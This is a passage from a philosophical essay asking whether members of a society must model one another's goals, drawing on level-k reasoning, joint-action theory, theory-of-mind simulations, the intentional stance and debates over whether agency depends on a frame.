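Here i is the agent deciding, j is the other agent and l is the level at which i reasons. S is the set of possible states of the physical world. M_{j,l−1} is the set of models of j that i considers possible, in which j reasons no deeper than level l−1. Each model specifies what j believes, wants and can do. The sign × means that IS_{i,l}, the set of interactive states, contains every pair of a state in S and a model in M_{j,l−1}. Agent i's belief is a probability distribution over these pairs. At level 0 there are no models of j, so i treats j's actions as noise in the environment.

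Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give an example that shows why the level matters. Two mice compete for one piece of cheese, and mouse b sees mouse a walk away from it. Mouse a may be bluffing, or it may just be bad at picking up the scent. Suppose the cheese is either on the left or on the right. The levels then work as follows:

- At level 0, a mouse considers only the two places where the cheese could be and follows its nose.
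- At level 1, mouse b also considers whether mouse a has a good nose or a bad one. This makes 2 × 2 = 4 interactive states, and b can now treat a's movements as a clue.
- At level 2, mouse a realises that b is reading its movements, so it has a reason to bluff.
- At level 3, mouse b can suspect a bluff.

The formula also separates models of others from models of oneself. At level 1, i's interactive states don't represent i's own goals. Those goals are in the scoring rule that i uses to rank results and make choices, but i has no model of that rule. A model of i first appears at level 2, inside i's model of j, as the agent that j takes i to be. This resembles Mead's idea that people come to see themselves through others, although the formula doesn't show that selves develop that way.

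There are two reasons to stop at a finite level. First, without levels the definition would be circular, because i's states would include j's beliefs about i's states, which would include i's beliefs about j's. Starting from level 0 avoids this. Second, Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the number of interactive states grows very quickly and that limited computation restricts the depth of recursion. Adding agents also increases the number of states. With two states of the world and ten candidate models for each of the other agents, there are 20 combinations for a pair of agents, 200 for a group of three and two billion for a group of ten. This is another reason not to require each member to model every other individually.

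Game theorists use the same device, which they call level-K reasoning. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which an agent at level K assumes that everyone else reasons at level K−1. Level-0 agents ignore the others and either act at random or take whatever option looks best locally. Suppose A reasons at level 2 in a group of three. A models B and C as level-1 agents, each of whom models the other two as level-0 agents. Once A has worked out what B and C would do, it can treat them as predictable parts of the environment and solve an ordinary single-agent problem.

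An agent that stops at level 2 assumes that everyone else reasons less deeply than it does, so two such agents are both wrong about each other. No finite level of such reasoning amounts to common knowledge either. People manage without working through the levels one at a time. When he says "step" and she nods, both can tell that the warning got through, and neither has to work out what the other thinks they think.

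### Three components and three jobs

A small puzzle shows what each kind of model can and can't do. Three identical components must each choose one of three jobs without communicating, and each one's goal is to choose a job that neither of the others chooses. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations of choices, and in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of them the components choose different jobs. If each chooses at random, they all succeed about 22% of the time.

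Reasoning about the others makes things worse. Suppose a level-0 component takes job 1 by default. A level-1 component expects the other two to take job 1, so it takes the next free one, job 2. But all three are identical, so they all take job 2. Level-2 components expect this and all take job 1, and level-3 components all take job 2. If the level-1 components instead toss a coin between jobs 2 and 3, none of them takes job 1, so they still never succeed.

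Joint planning, which Shum and colleagues also describe, only returns the components to their original success rate. Each agent imagines a single "team-agent" that controls everyone, then finds the best plan for the team and carries out its own part. In this puzzle, six plans are equally good. If each component picks one of them at random and does its part, it is equally likely to end up with any of the three jobs, so the group again succeeds in 6 of 27 cases.

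No shared strategy can do better as long as the components are interchangeable and make their random choices independently. If each takes jobs 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, their chance of success is 6 × p₁ × p₂ × p₃, which is highest, at 6/27, when all three probabilities are one third. Common knowledge of everyone's goals wouldn't help, because it is the same for all three and gives none of them a reason to choose differently from the others.

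The components need a difference between them. Suppose three components stand in an order, and it is common knowledge what the order is and that the first takes job 1, the second job 2 and the third job 3. A component that reasons "I am the second of three, and the others know it" takes job 2 and expects the others to leave it free. The three now succeed every time. Storing the number two does not by itself give the component a self-model, because a place in an order isn't a goal or a belief. The component has a self-model if it also represents what it is aiming for, and it is modelling recursively if it represents that the others expect this of it.

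But an engineer could get the same result by building a different job into each of the three components. They would then succeed every time without modelling anything. Simmel used a similar arrangement, a body of officials, as a simplified picture of society, because each newcomer enters a post already defined for him. An official, though, knows that the post is his and has some idea what his colleagues expect of him. The engineer's components divide the work just as well without any such knowledge, so a smooth division of labour is not evidence that the parts model one another.

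The difference can matter when the task changes. In *On Computational Mechanisms for Shared Intentionality And Speculation on Rationality and Consciousness*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2023) describes the Centibots, a hundred small robots designed to spread through a building and map it together. They could exchange only the information that mapping required. Rushby imagines giving one of them the new goal of forming a line with the others to guide people to an exit. The robot can't pass the goal on, and the others won't work it out from seeing one robot stand by a door. Rushby argues that to explain a new goal, the sender needs a model of what the receiver already knows. For example, someone who wants help laying a log across a ravine will explain it differently to a person who has seen a log bridge before. This is a thought experiment, and it concerns robots that can communicate,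 which the three components can't. If the components' jobs changed, the engineer would have to assign the new ones.

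## Is recursive modelling necessary or sufficient for a society?

The engineer's three components divide up their work without modelling one another, but this leaves open whether components could form a society that way. A society in which some members represented nobody else's goals would refute the thick account. A lack of recursive modelling would not be enough, because the account doesn't require members to model each other's models.

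### Coordination without models

Ant colonies are the usual candidate for a society without recursive modelling. *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) points out that most groups that behave intelligently as a whole, such as ant colonies, beehives and networks of neurons, have members that are unaware of what drives their own behaviour or anyone else's. Ants still change how they mix when an infection enters the colony, much as people do in an epidemic. Soldier ants also die to save the colony's larvae, which *Emergent Functionality Among Intelligent Systems* (Castelfranchi and Conte, 1992) explains by natural selection. The ants don't plan the sacrifice, but it helps copies of their genes survive.

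De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij write in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game* that fixed roles and simple cues are enough to describe how lions, wolves and chimpanzees hunt together. The animals may still model one another, and researchers disagree about whether any species besides humans has a theory of mind.

A defender of the thick account can accept all of this and deny that an ant colony is a society. The objection works only if it is one. Biologists call ants "social insects", but that doesn't settle the matter, because Wilson's definition of a society doesn't include modelling. But anyone who answers every counterexample this way makes the thick account true by stipulation. The defender also needs a reason for requiring modelling, such as evidence that creatures that model each other can do things that ants can't.

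### Young children

Young children are harder to exclude, since nearly everyone would count a two-year-old as a member of her family. In experiments by Felix Warneken and colleagues, children of 18 and 24 months played simple games that needed two people, and they tried to bring the adult back in when he stopped. Yet most children under about four fail the standard test of whether they understand false beliefs. In the test, a doll puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and a second doll moves it to a box. When asked where the first doll will look for the marble, younger children usually choose the box.

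Bratman's conditions for acting together include intentions about the other person's intentions. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie doubts that all joint action requires so much sophistication. A lecture page, *Pacherie's Objection to Bratman on Shared Intention*, quotes her as saying that young children seem to act jointly and intentionally without it.

Another philosopher, Stephen Butterfill, raises a problem of circularity. Several psychologists think that children learn about minds partly by doing things with other people. If acting together already required children to think about intentions, it couldn't explain how they learn to do so. Bratman's defenders can't easily reply that only difficult cases require such thoughts, because people seem to need them most when their partner is unfamiliar or their aim is new, and small children sometimes act with others in those circumstances.

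Bratman can answer that he originally presented his conditions as necessary but now claims only that they are sufficient, so a child who acts jointly without meeting them is not a counterexample. This answer doesn't help defenders of the thick account, which states a necessary condition. They have to argue that toddlers have simpler other-models.

Most of the less demanding theories of joint action support them. Deborah Tollefsen replaces Bratman's common knowledge with joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and are aware of doing so together. The child must also see what the adult's present movements are aimed at. Butterfill requires only that the partners act towards the same goal, and that each expects the other to do so and expects the goal to result from both their efforts. Both theories require a child to represent the adult's goal, but not to think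 about the adult's beliefs. Representing the goal is enough for an other-model, so a child can have one and still fail the marble test.

Pacherie's own proposal, "shared intention lite", uses the economist Michael Bacharach's idea of team reasoning. Suppose two players each choose High or Low without talking. They get £10 each if both choose High, £1 each if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. A player who asks "What should I do?" can conclude only that she should match the other player's choice. If she asks "What should we do?", she can conclude that both should choose High, and so she chooses High. On Pacherie's account, partners think of themselves as a team, and each believes that the other does too. This is less than Bratman requires, but each partner still represents something about the other's mind.

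The "minimal architecture" for joint action proposed by Cordula Vesper and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the thick account. In it, an agent has to represent its own task and an outcome that it can't achieve alone, but not who or what will supply the rest. It monitors progress, predicts what will happen next and makes its own movements easier to predict, for example by keeping them regular. Someone carrying a table down a straight corridor might work like this, attending only to the table's tilt and her own grip. If toddlers always act together in this way, they have no models of others. They do try to bring back a partner who has stopped, which suggests that they represent more than that, though a sceptic could compare this to pressing the button on a toy that has gone quiet.

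The self-model requirement is a bigger problem for the thick account. A toddler can want a ball without representing that she wants it. If she doesn't represent it, the thick account implies that she isn't yet a member of the society raising her, even though its other members model her goals all day.

### Dependence that nobody represents

Castelfranchi, from whom Gershenson took his strict idea of social action, is also a critic of the thick account. He and Rosaria Conte argue that society is "out there" as well as in people's minds. They object to a "hypercognitive" view in AI research, which holds that agents know what the others believe and want, know that the others know this too, and have social relationships only to the extent that they represent them.

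They give dependence as an example of a relationship that exists whether or not anyone represents it. In their definition, two agents x and y depend on each other for a goal p if x can do a, y can do b, and

(a is done and b is done) → eventually (x obtains p and y obtains p).

The definition says nothing about what either agent believes about the other. In one of Castelfranchi and Conte's examples, two vandals arrive separately at an art gallery, each intending to destroy the same picture. A guard stops one of them, which leaves the other free to tear it. Each gets what she wanted because of what the other did, without having planned it. Castelfranchi and Conte then consider who, if anyone, has a joint plan in mind:

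| Kind of cooperation | Who has the joint plan in mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nobody | The vandals know nothing of each other's plans |
| Intentional | Both agents | The vandals agree that one will distract the guard |
| Out-designed | A third party | A collector arranges for both to act, because she owns other pictures by the same artist and wants their value to rise |
| Functional | Nobody, but the effect of the behaviour keeps it going | Buyers and sellers raise the quality of goods while pursuing their own ends |

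In the market, sellers only want to sell and buyers only want something useful. Buyers avoid bad goods, so producers of better ones stay in business and quality rises. This rise helps to explain why people continue to buy and sell as they do, so it isn't an accident. By contrast, if a lion roars to another lion and a gazelle hears it and runs away, the effect on the gazelle is an accident. Castelfranchi and Conte don't count the roar as communication with the gazelle, even if it helps her. Their view is narrower than the thin account, because they don't treat every signal that one thing receives from another as social.

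On the thick account, dependence is real but isn't enough for a society. Fig trees and the wasps that pollinate them cannot reproduce without each other, yet few people would say they form a society. Castelfranchi and Conte also don't regard the accidental case as true cooperation. Similarly, if the collector's two vandals never learn of each other, they don't form a society of two, although the collector may form one with each of them.

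The market is a better example for the critics, since it belongs to a society by anyone's standard. But buyers and sellers model one another. A seller knows that customers want something useful, and customers know that he wants their money. Nobody has to represent the effect on quality. The thick account can therefore allow a society to contain much that none of its members represent, as long as they represent one another's goals.

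In *The Organisation of Sociality*, Panzarasa and Jennings use both ideas to model multi-agent systems. A network of dependence creates and shapes a system, but an agent is "socio-cognitive" only if it represents the others as having minds of their own. This division seems sensible because dependence explains why two people need each other to move a table, while modelling explains why one of them slows down for the other at a step.

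### Enemies and partners

"Only if" leaves open whether modelling is enough for a society. The verdicts so far rest on the assumption that it is, including the verdict that two chess players form a society. This assumption is hard to accept for enemies. Suppose two snipers have watched each other for a week. Each knows what the other wants, what he himself wants and what the other expects him to do next. Weber would say that they have a social relationship, but they don't have the shared arrangements of a society in the everyday sense. More accurate models would only make them more dangerous to each other, so they must lack something other than better models.

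The philosopher John Searle answered this question with a thought experiment about a business school. Its graduates have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each believes he can best help humanity by pursuing his own interests, and intends to do so. All this is common knowledge among them, but each acts on his own. In another version, they meet on graduation day and make a pact that each will help humanity by pursuing his own interests. They may then behave exactly as they would have without the pact, but now each is doing his part in something they are doing together.

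Searle concluded that people who act together have a special kind of attitude, "we intend", that can't be reduced to individual intentions and beliefs about other people's intentions. This attitude presupposes a sense of other people as possible partners. Bratman would deny that acting together requires a special attitude. His conditions exclude the graduates without a pact because they don't intend their plans to fit together. On both accounts, the graduates know each other's goals but aren't acting together.

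However, acting together isn't the same as forming a society. Graduates who never made the pact, but who lived in one country, traded with one another and obeyed the same laws, would be an ordinary market society. Searle's case shows that modelling isn't enough for joint action, but it gives a defender of the thick account little reason to require a "we intend" of every society.

Margaret Gilbert's answer applies more directly, because she uses it to explain what social groups are. If a man and a woman are out for a walk together and he strides ahead, she is entitled to complain. If he wants to go home, he can't properly just leave. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which people make when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others and this is common knowledge between them. After that, no one can cancel the commitment alone. The snipers have made no such commitment,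 so one may be furious when the other moves unexpectedly, but he has no right to object.

Gilbert therefore adds rights and obligations to modelling. A man could predict with certainty that his companion will wait for him without having a right to it. Bratman doubts that acting together always involves such obligations, since two people could sing a duet after each has announced that he may stop whenever he likes. Gilbert's theory is also hard to apply to large populations, whose members have never met. She replies that people can express their readiness to everyone in a population at once, without knowing them individually.

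Adding joint commitment to the thick account would exclude the snipers, but it would also make the problem of young children worse. A toddler who can't yet attribute false beliefs is unlikely to have common knowledge of a commitment. The account could instead add a looser requirement, "shared arrangements". The snipers have none, while a family has many, even if its youngest member couldn't describe them.

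### What modelling achieves in simulations

Researchers have measured whether modelling other agents helps an agent in simulated games. They count orders of theory of mind differently from how Dennett counts orders of intentionality. In their scheme, a zero-order agent tracks only others' behaviour. A first-order agent also represents others' goals or beliefs, as the thick account requires. Recursive modelling starts at second order.

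In the communication game studied by de Weerd and colleagues, two players each have a counter in the middle of a three-by-three board. Only the Sender knows where both counters should end up. He moves first and can communicate only through his moves. The Receiver then chooses a square for her counter, and both learn only whether they succeeded. The game ends when the pair has succeeded with all 56 arrangements used.

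A zero-order Sender expects the Receiver to respond to the same series of moves in the same way each time. If a series sent her to the wrong square, he expects it to send her there again. But she has learned that the square was wrong, so next time she goes somewhere else, and the pair does worse than chance. A first-order agent avoids some of this by working out what it would do in the other's place. The table gives the average number of failures before a pair could communicate every arrangement.

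| Sender | Receiver | Sender prefers short routes | Sender prefers short routes through the Receiver's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | Zero-order | 771 | 776 |
| First-order | Zero-order | 221 | 225 |
| Zero-order | First-order | 49 | 7 |
| First-order | First-order | 139 | 85 |
| Second-order | First-order | 52 | 0 |
| Second-order | Second-order | 144 | 0 |

Modelling clearly helps, especially when the Receiver does it. But pairs in which both agents are first-order fail more often than pairs in which only the Receiver is, because each agent starts by wrongly treating the other as zero-order. Even so, only pairs in which both agents model each other could be societies on the thick account.

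Second-order modelling helps most when the Sender prefers to pass through the Receiver's target. Suppose he has to finish in the top left corner and wants to send her to the top right. If he reaches the top right by going right and then up, a first-order Receiver can't tell whether he means that square or the one below it. If he goes up and then right, she knows he means the top right, because he could have indicated the top middle square by a shorter route. A second-order Sender foresees how she will read each route and takes the clear one, so the pair never fails.

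Modelling also helps rivals. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How Much Does it Help to Know What She Knows you Know?*, compared agents in four competitive games, including rock–paper–scissors. If an opponent has mostly played paper, a zero-order agent plays scissors. A first-order agent that has itself mostly played paper expects the opponent to play scissors, so it plays rock. They had agents play 20 games in a row against the same opponent and averaged the scores over 500 such trials for each combination of learning speeds. Across the four games, first-order agents clearly beat zero-order ones and second-order agents clearly beat first-order ones, but third-order agents had little advantage over second-order ones. They report that a fourth order helped only in special circumstances. One player's gain in these games is the other's loss, so modelling can't make the pair better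 off overall.

Negotiation mixes cooperation with rivalry. In the game used in *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd and colleagues, 2015), two players trade coloured chips that they need to cross a board. They score 100 points for each step towards a private goal, 500 more for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip. A good trade can help both, but neither knows the other's goal at the start. First-order modelling had limited benefits, while second-order modelling helped greatly because it let agents consider how to communicate their interests. Human players also reasoned at second order when their computer partner could do so. De Weerd later found that agents with theory of mind scored higher when more features of the environment changed over time, because others' behaviour was then harder to predict without theory of mind.

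### Modelling others and sharing a goal

Modelling another agent's goal is different from sharing it. *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) varies the two separately in a simulation. The simulation uses active inference, a theory in which agents revise their beliefs and choose actions to reduce the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense. Two agents look for food on a ring of 60 cells. Neither knows its own position, and each gets only a yes-or-no chemical signal at every step. One agent's sense is strong (0.99 on a scale from 0.01 to 0.99) and the other's is weak (0.05). They share one target, and each also has its own.

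With theory of mind switched on, the weak agent uses its partner's movements as clues to its own position. Goal alignment makes both agents ignore their private targets. Kaufmann and colleagues ran each of the four combinations 180 times. They scored the system by

F = D_KL(q ‖ p),

where q is how the agents' positions are spread around the food, p is a bell curve centred on the food, and D_KL measures how far q departs from p. A lower score is better.

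| Theory of mind | Goal alignment | Weak agent | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Slow to find a target | Baseline |
| Yes | No | Faster | No apparent improvement |
| No | Yes | Slower than with theory of mind alone | Better |
| Yes | Yes | Clearly better | Best |

Theory of mind alone therefore helped the weak agent, which had it, but not the system. The weak agent found targets sooner, but both agents still went for private targets about as often as for the shared one. Goal alignment did help the system, though this result was largely built into the setup, since agents with only one target left are bound to end up near it more often. The most informative comparison, between the last two rows, shows that once the agents shared a goal, theory of mind improved the system's performance as well as the weak agent's.

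Even the best pair doesn't meet the thick account's standard. The strong agent estimates where its partner is but gives the estimate no weight when it acts, so the estimate isn't an other-model. Ignoring the estimate helped, because the weak agent's wandering would have misled the strong one. The weak agent doesn't have to discover what its partner wants, because the programmers supplied that information. Kaufmann and colleagues present the simulation as exploratory and warn that an agent with too much theory of mind may follow a partner who is just as lost.

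The evidence from people points the same way but is less direct. Harré and colleagues call a group collectively intelligent to the extent that it processes more information as a whole than its members would separately. They say that theory of mind predicts how well human groups perform, and they hypothesise that AI systems with a theory of mind could improve groups further. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,356 groups by Riedl and colleagues, in which social perceptiveness strongly predicted collective intelligence. Researchers often measure social perceptiveness by having people judge what someone is thinking or feeling from a picture of their eyes. Such correlations don't prove that modelling causes the better performance. They may also apply mainly to strangers who work together for a few hours, since expert basketball players devote less attention to their own teammates than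 novices do.

### From better coordination to a society

These results concern the empirical question of whether modelling improves coordination, not the conceptual question of whether it makes a group a society. Even if every simulation had found that mutual modelling made groups perform worse, a defender of the thick account could still hold it, because a quarrelsome family whose members understand each other's aims well is still a society. Likewise, the engineer's three components would not become a society by performing perfectly.

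The results can still show whether the thick account draws a useful distinction. If groups whose members modelled one another were no different from other groups, there would be little reason to reserve a word for them. The communication game gives some support for the distinction, since a second-order Sender and a first-order Receiver can understand new messages at the first attempt. But this happened only when the Sender preferred routes through the Receiver's target, and one-sided modelling sometimes worked better than mutual modelling.

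Performance also can't show whether a group that once relied on modelling still does. De Weerd and colleagues think that theory of mind is unlikely to matter once a pair has a working code, because both can just repeat what succeeded before. If their models no longer guide anything, the thick account seems to imply that the pair stopped being a society when they learned to communicate perfectly. A defender could avoid this by counting models that are ready for use if something goes wrong. An experimenter could test for such models by telling the Sender that he has a new partner who doesn't know the code. A Sender who still modelled his partner could change his moves immediately, while one who relied on habit would change them only after the new partner went to the wrong square.

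## Does the answer depend on who describes the system?

The test with a new partner assumes that whether a Sender models his partner doesn't depend on who is watching. Followers of Dennett may doubt this. If calling something an agent is only a way of predicting it, then whether a system contains agents, and perhaps whether they form a society, could depend on who is predicting and what they want to know.

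### Membership by prediction

The intentional stance suggests a test in which an observer predicts a component's behaviour once from its design and once from beliefs and goals, and counts it as an agent if the second method works better. "Better" has to include effort as well as accuracy, because an observer could in principle predict everything from physics. The observer then does the same for the whole system. The boiler fails this test because its wiring diagram gives the right predictions. A person carrying a table passes easily, because nobody has a comparable description of her design and an observer can predict a good deal from "she wants to turn left".

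In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit applies the test at two levels, looking for systems where it helps to treat both the whole and its parts as agents. Claude suggests examples in their conversation, and Kulveit agrees with the idea behind them. It often helps to think of a corporation as having goals, strategies and beliefs about its market. An ant colony may also be easier to predict from goals such as protecting the queen and growing than from encounters between ants. A random crowd fails the test as a whole, because individual behaviour and crowd physics predict it better than treating it as an agent does.

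Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that represents the whole and its parts as the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract wouldn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also cover conflicts between levels, such as a whole that gains agency at its parts' expense, and goals that one level has about another. For example, a corporation might want its employees to be more loyal. Such a corporation represents something about what its members want, but the thick account concerns what the members represent about one another. A firm and two of its departments could all pass Kulveit's test without either department representing the other's goals.

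Bruce Edmonds, who builds computer simulations of societies, proposed a similar test for being part of a group. He defines an agent as socially embedded in a group to the extent that a modeller does better by including the whole network of agents than by treating the agent as alone in a single, uniform environment. A model of a wheat farmer who watches only the market price may not need to include individual customers, but a model of a shopkeeper whose customers gossip about her probably does. Edmonds accepts that the result depends on the modeller's aims and methods. His test could count ants as socially embedded, because it doesn't require the embedded agent to model anyone.

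### A formula for intent

The toy model from the comments on Kulveit's post, which supplied the matching-pennies example, replaces the observer's judgement with a formula. Let D be the choices open to an agent, W the possible states of the world and O the possible outcomes. A known rule G gives the probability of each outcome for each choice and world. A choice d* shows intent if there are some beliefs ζ and some utilities u for which d* is the only choice that maximises

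E[u(o)], where w is drawn from ζ(d) and o from G(d, w).

Here ζ(d) gives the probabilities of the possible worlds if the agent chooses d, so the agent may believe that the world depends on its choice. For a group A, the model combines the members' choices into one and treats everyone else's choices as part of the world:

D_A = the product of D_i for every i in A

W_A = W × the product of D_i for every i not in A

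The same test therefore applies to one player or to both together. In matching pennies, each player can choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin. Suppose the first player gets 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. An observer could explain her toss by the belief that the second player will choose the opposite of any fixed choice she makes:

| Her choice | What she believes he will do | Expected value |
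|---|---|---|
| Heads | Choose tails | 0 |
| Tails | Choose heads | 0 |
| Toss | Toss | 0.5 |

Tossing the coin is her single best choice, and the reverse belief explains his choice. If she believed that his choice didn't depend on hers, tossing would be worth the average of choosing heads and choosing tails, so it couldn't be better than both.

When both players are modelled as one agent, their two coin tosses still show no intent, because no other player remains whose move could depend on theirs. If she chooses heads and he chooses tails, the pair does show intent, because an observer can assign that outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0, which makes every other combination worth at most 0.5.

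But the formula makes intent very easy to attribute. A boiler that fires when it could have stayed off counts as having intent, because an observer can assign a utility of 1 to firing and 0 to staying off. Even a rock counts, because its only "choice" is trivially the best one. The prediction test is stricter because attributing beliefs and goals to a system must make it easier to predict, and this isn't true of a rock. The commenter offers the model only as a start and lists several theories that a full version would need.

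The observer supplies the beliefs, which is the more important limitation for the dispute over societies. A machine that always tosses a coin would make the same choice as the first player without representing the second player. The formula can therefore show that a choice makes sense as a response to another agent, but not that the chooser was thinking about that agent.

### What each side can take from the stance

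The intentional stance helps the thin account by making it easier for something to count as an agent. Critics who call the parts of a layered system mere machinery have to explain why predictions based on goals sometimes work so well for those parts. However, the thin account doesn't require the parts to be agents, so it needs this help only against critics who do. Counting more things as agents also revives the complaint that the account's terms no longer exclude much.

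The thick account benefits in another way, because components can take the stance themselves, and doing so affects how they act. The man carrying the table slows down at the step because he treats his partner as an agent. A defender of the thick account can use Dennett's criterion to decide which components are agents, then count them as a society only if they take the stance towards one another and themselves.

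A follower of Dennett could reply that "he takes the stance" is itself a description that somebody finds useful. An observer could equally say that the pump believes the boiler wants hot water moved. That description lets us predict only that the pump will start when the signal arrives, which we can already predict from the wiring diagram. The description of the man lets us predict more. If a neighbour tells him that his partner has decided to put the table in the garden, he will probably head for the back door, even though her pushes and pulls haven't changed.

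This suggests an experiment in which we change one component's goal while keeping its usual signals the same, give another component new evidence of the change, and see whether the second one adjusts. In the central heating, raising the set point from 20 to 22 degrees when the room is at 15 leaves the thermostat's switch closed. The boiler keeps running, and no evidence about the set point would change that.

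Some heating controls send the boiler a number instead of an on-off signal, which makes the boiler harder to classify. If the number is the thermostat's set point, the boiler stores the thermostat's goal and acts on it. But if the boiler uses the number only to adjust its flame, the number is just one of the boiler's own settings. The boiler would come closer to having an other-model if it kept the number separate from its own target, such as saving gas, and used the number to predict what the thermostat would do. An engineer could check this by examining what the stored number affects.

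### Applying the stance to oneself

One way to remove the outside observer is to have the agent observe itself. A commenter in a forum discussion defined an agent as something that applies the intentional stance to itself, so that it takes its own planning into account when it plans. The commenter credited the idea to the neuroscientist Karl Friston but, when asked for a source, could only recall podcast interviews, so it is safer to treat the definition as the commenter's own.

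The commenter thinks that treating oneself as a planner with a firm boundary makes the world simpler to model. Treating oneself this way can also make the description true. Someone who expects to finish an essay on Friday may therefore turn down an invitation for Thursday, which makes her more likely to finish. If she does, she has evidence that she is the sort of person who carries out plans.

This definition is much narrower than Dennett's. It excludes thermostats and probably toddlers, but includes the delivery robot that checks its own goal before accepting an order. It covers only half of what the thick account requires, since the robot would still qualify if it were alone. It also still depends partly on an observer, because somebody has to decide whether the robot is applying the stance to itself or just reading a stored address.

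### Termites and ships

Dennett's own picture of the self creates a different problem for the thick account. Jenann Ismael's *Saving the Baby* (2006) quotes a passage in which Dennett and Nicholas Humphrey compare a mind to a termite colony. The colony builds mounds, explores its territory and sends out raiding parties, but each termite does its own work without a master plan. Similarly, they suggest, nothing in a person's head corresponds to the self. As Ismael reads Dennett, the story the brain composes about a central "I" is a useful fiction that doesn't control behaviour.

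If that were right, people would have stories about their goals but no self-models in the thick account's sense, because a self-model has to guide what its owner does. Human groups would then fail the thick account's test. Ismael admits, though, that Dennett isn't consistent. In other passages, Dennett gives these stories a central part in planning and self-control, which would make them self-models.

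Ismael's alternative is a ship that steers by a map. By "ship" she means the vessel with its crew, instruments and computers. Navigation runs in a cycle:

1. Crew members take sightings and instrument readings.
2. The ship's position goes on the map.
3. Officers or a computer compare it with the destination and choose a course.
4. The crew carry out the resulting commands, and new readings show how far the ship has moved.

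The map combines information that no single sailor has, and the result guides the ship. In *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (2010), Ismael calls this self-governance and contrasts it with self-organisation, where order comes from parts responding to local conditions. For example, when food becomes scarce, slime mould cells gather without a central plan by releasing a chemical and moving towards where it is most concentrated.

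Self-governance makes behaviour more flexible. A ship may turn left at a lighthouse on one voyage and right on the next, because its response depends on where it is going. A self-organising system can adapt too, but more slowly, through repeated pressure from its surroundings. A self-governing system also gives outsiders one place to intervene, which an ant colony lacks. For example, a legislature that wants Walmart to stop selling bullets can order the head office to arrange it.

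Ismael therefore thinks, unlike Dennett, that there is a principled line between literal and "as if" descriptions of goals. She thinks descriptions of goals are literally true of self-governing systems, because a process with the form of deliberation produces their behaviour. The difference is visible only at a middle level of description, since a physicist following particles would miss it, as would someone watching from far away. But it isn't arbitrary, because removing the map would change how the ship can behave.

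The self-model belongs to the whole ship, however. Ismael stipulates that each crew member follows a simple script and has no overall picture. She treats courts in a similar way, since an opinion of the US Supreme Court belongs to the court and not to any one justice. Whether a whole governs itself is therefore a separate question from whether its parts model one another:

| | Parts model one another and themselves | Parts do not |
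|---|---|---|
| The whole steers by a self-model | Army under central command | Ismael's ship |
| The whole has no self-model | Free market | Ant colony |

On the thick account, the army and the market can be societies, while the ship and the colony are not. A real ship's crew would belong with the army, because sailors know much about what their shipmates want. Ismael's distinction thus shows that a self-model can have a real function inside a system, which the thick account needs. But we can't infer anything about the lower components of a hierarchy from finding a self-model at the top.

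### Is agency relative to a frame?

Some recent writers think that observers have more influence than Ismael allows. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that applying each condition requires a choice:

- **Boundary:** When a person uses a stick to feel the way, an observer can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
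- **Source of action:** Whether an action comes from the system depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.
- **Goal:** An observer could describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees as wanting 20 degrees. A reward function that scores every outcome as zero fits any behaviour at all, so the observer needs some rule for excluding empty goals.
- **Adaptation:** A device that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

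Abel and colleagues call these four choices a reference frame and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to such a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof to later work. They don't settle how to choose a frame, but they suggest predictive power as a possible criterion.

They describe the choices as arbitrary, but their examples show only that an observer has to choose, not that every choice is equally good. Saying "it wants 20 degrees" of the broken thermostat tells us only that it always produces the same setting. Saying it of a working thermostat lets us predict what the thermostat will do if somebody opens a window.

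*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It instead divides systems into three ordered classes of information processing and allows agency only in the highest. But a property can depend on a frame and still be objective. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone can check both statements. Agency could work the same way if observers stated their frames precisely, which they seldom do.

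Rajcic and Søgaard take a stronger position on goals, arguing that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Suppose a mouse "collects" black holes and falls into one whichever way it moves. Random movement then looks the same as perfect pursuit of the goal. Even if the mouse goes after ordinary cheese instead, an observer may be unable to tell whether it wants this piece, any piece or just something yellow.

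Looking inside a system doesn't necessarily reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The result is weak evidence about more complex systems, because the tasks differed only in the data the networks had to separate, and the classifier was given only their weights, not what they did with an input. Failing to find a goal by one method also doesn't show that nothing inside the network represents it.

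Their discussion of animals matters more for the thick account. They cite research suggesting that mice track their progress through a task and needn't represent the goal. If so, a mouse can pursue cheese successfully without a self-model. An observer who says the mouse wants cheese therefore hasn't shown that it has the self-model the thick account requires.

Hallgren makes the case for several frames with the slime mould, which can find the shortest path to food through a maze. A control theorist can describe its tubes as feedback loops:

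dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

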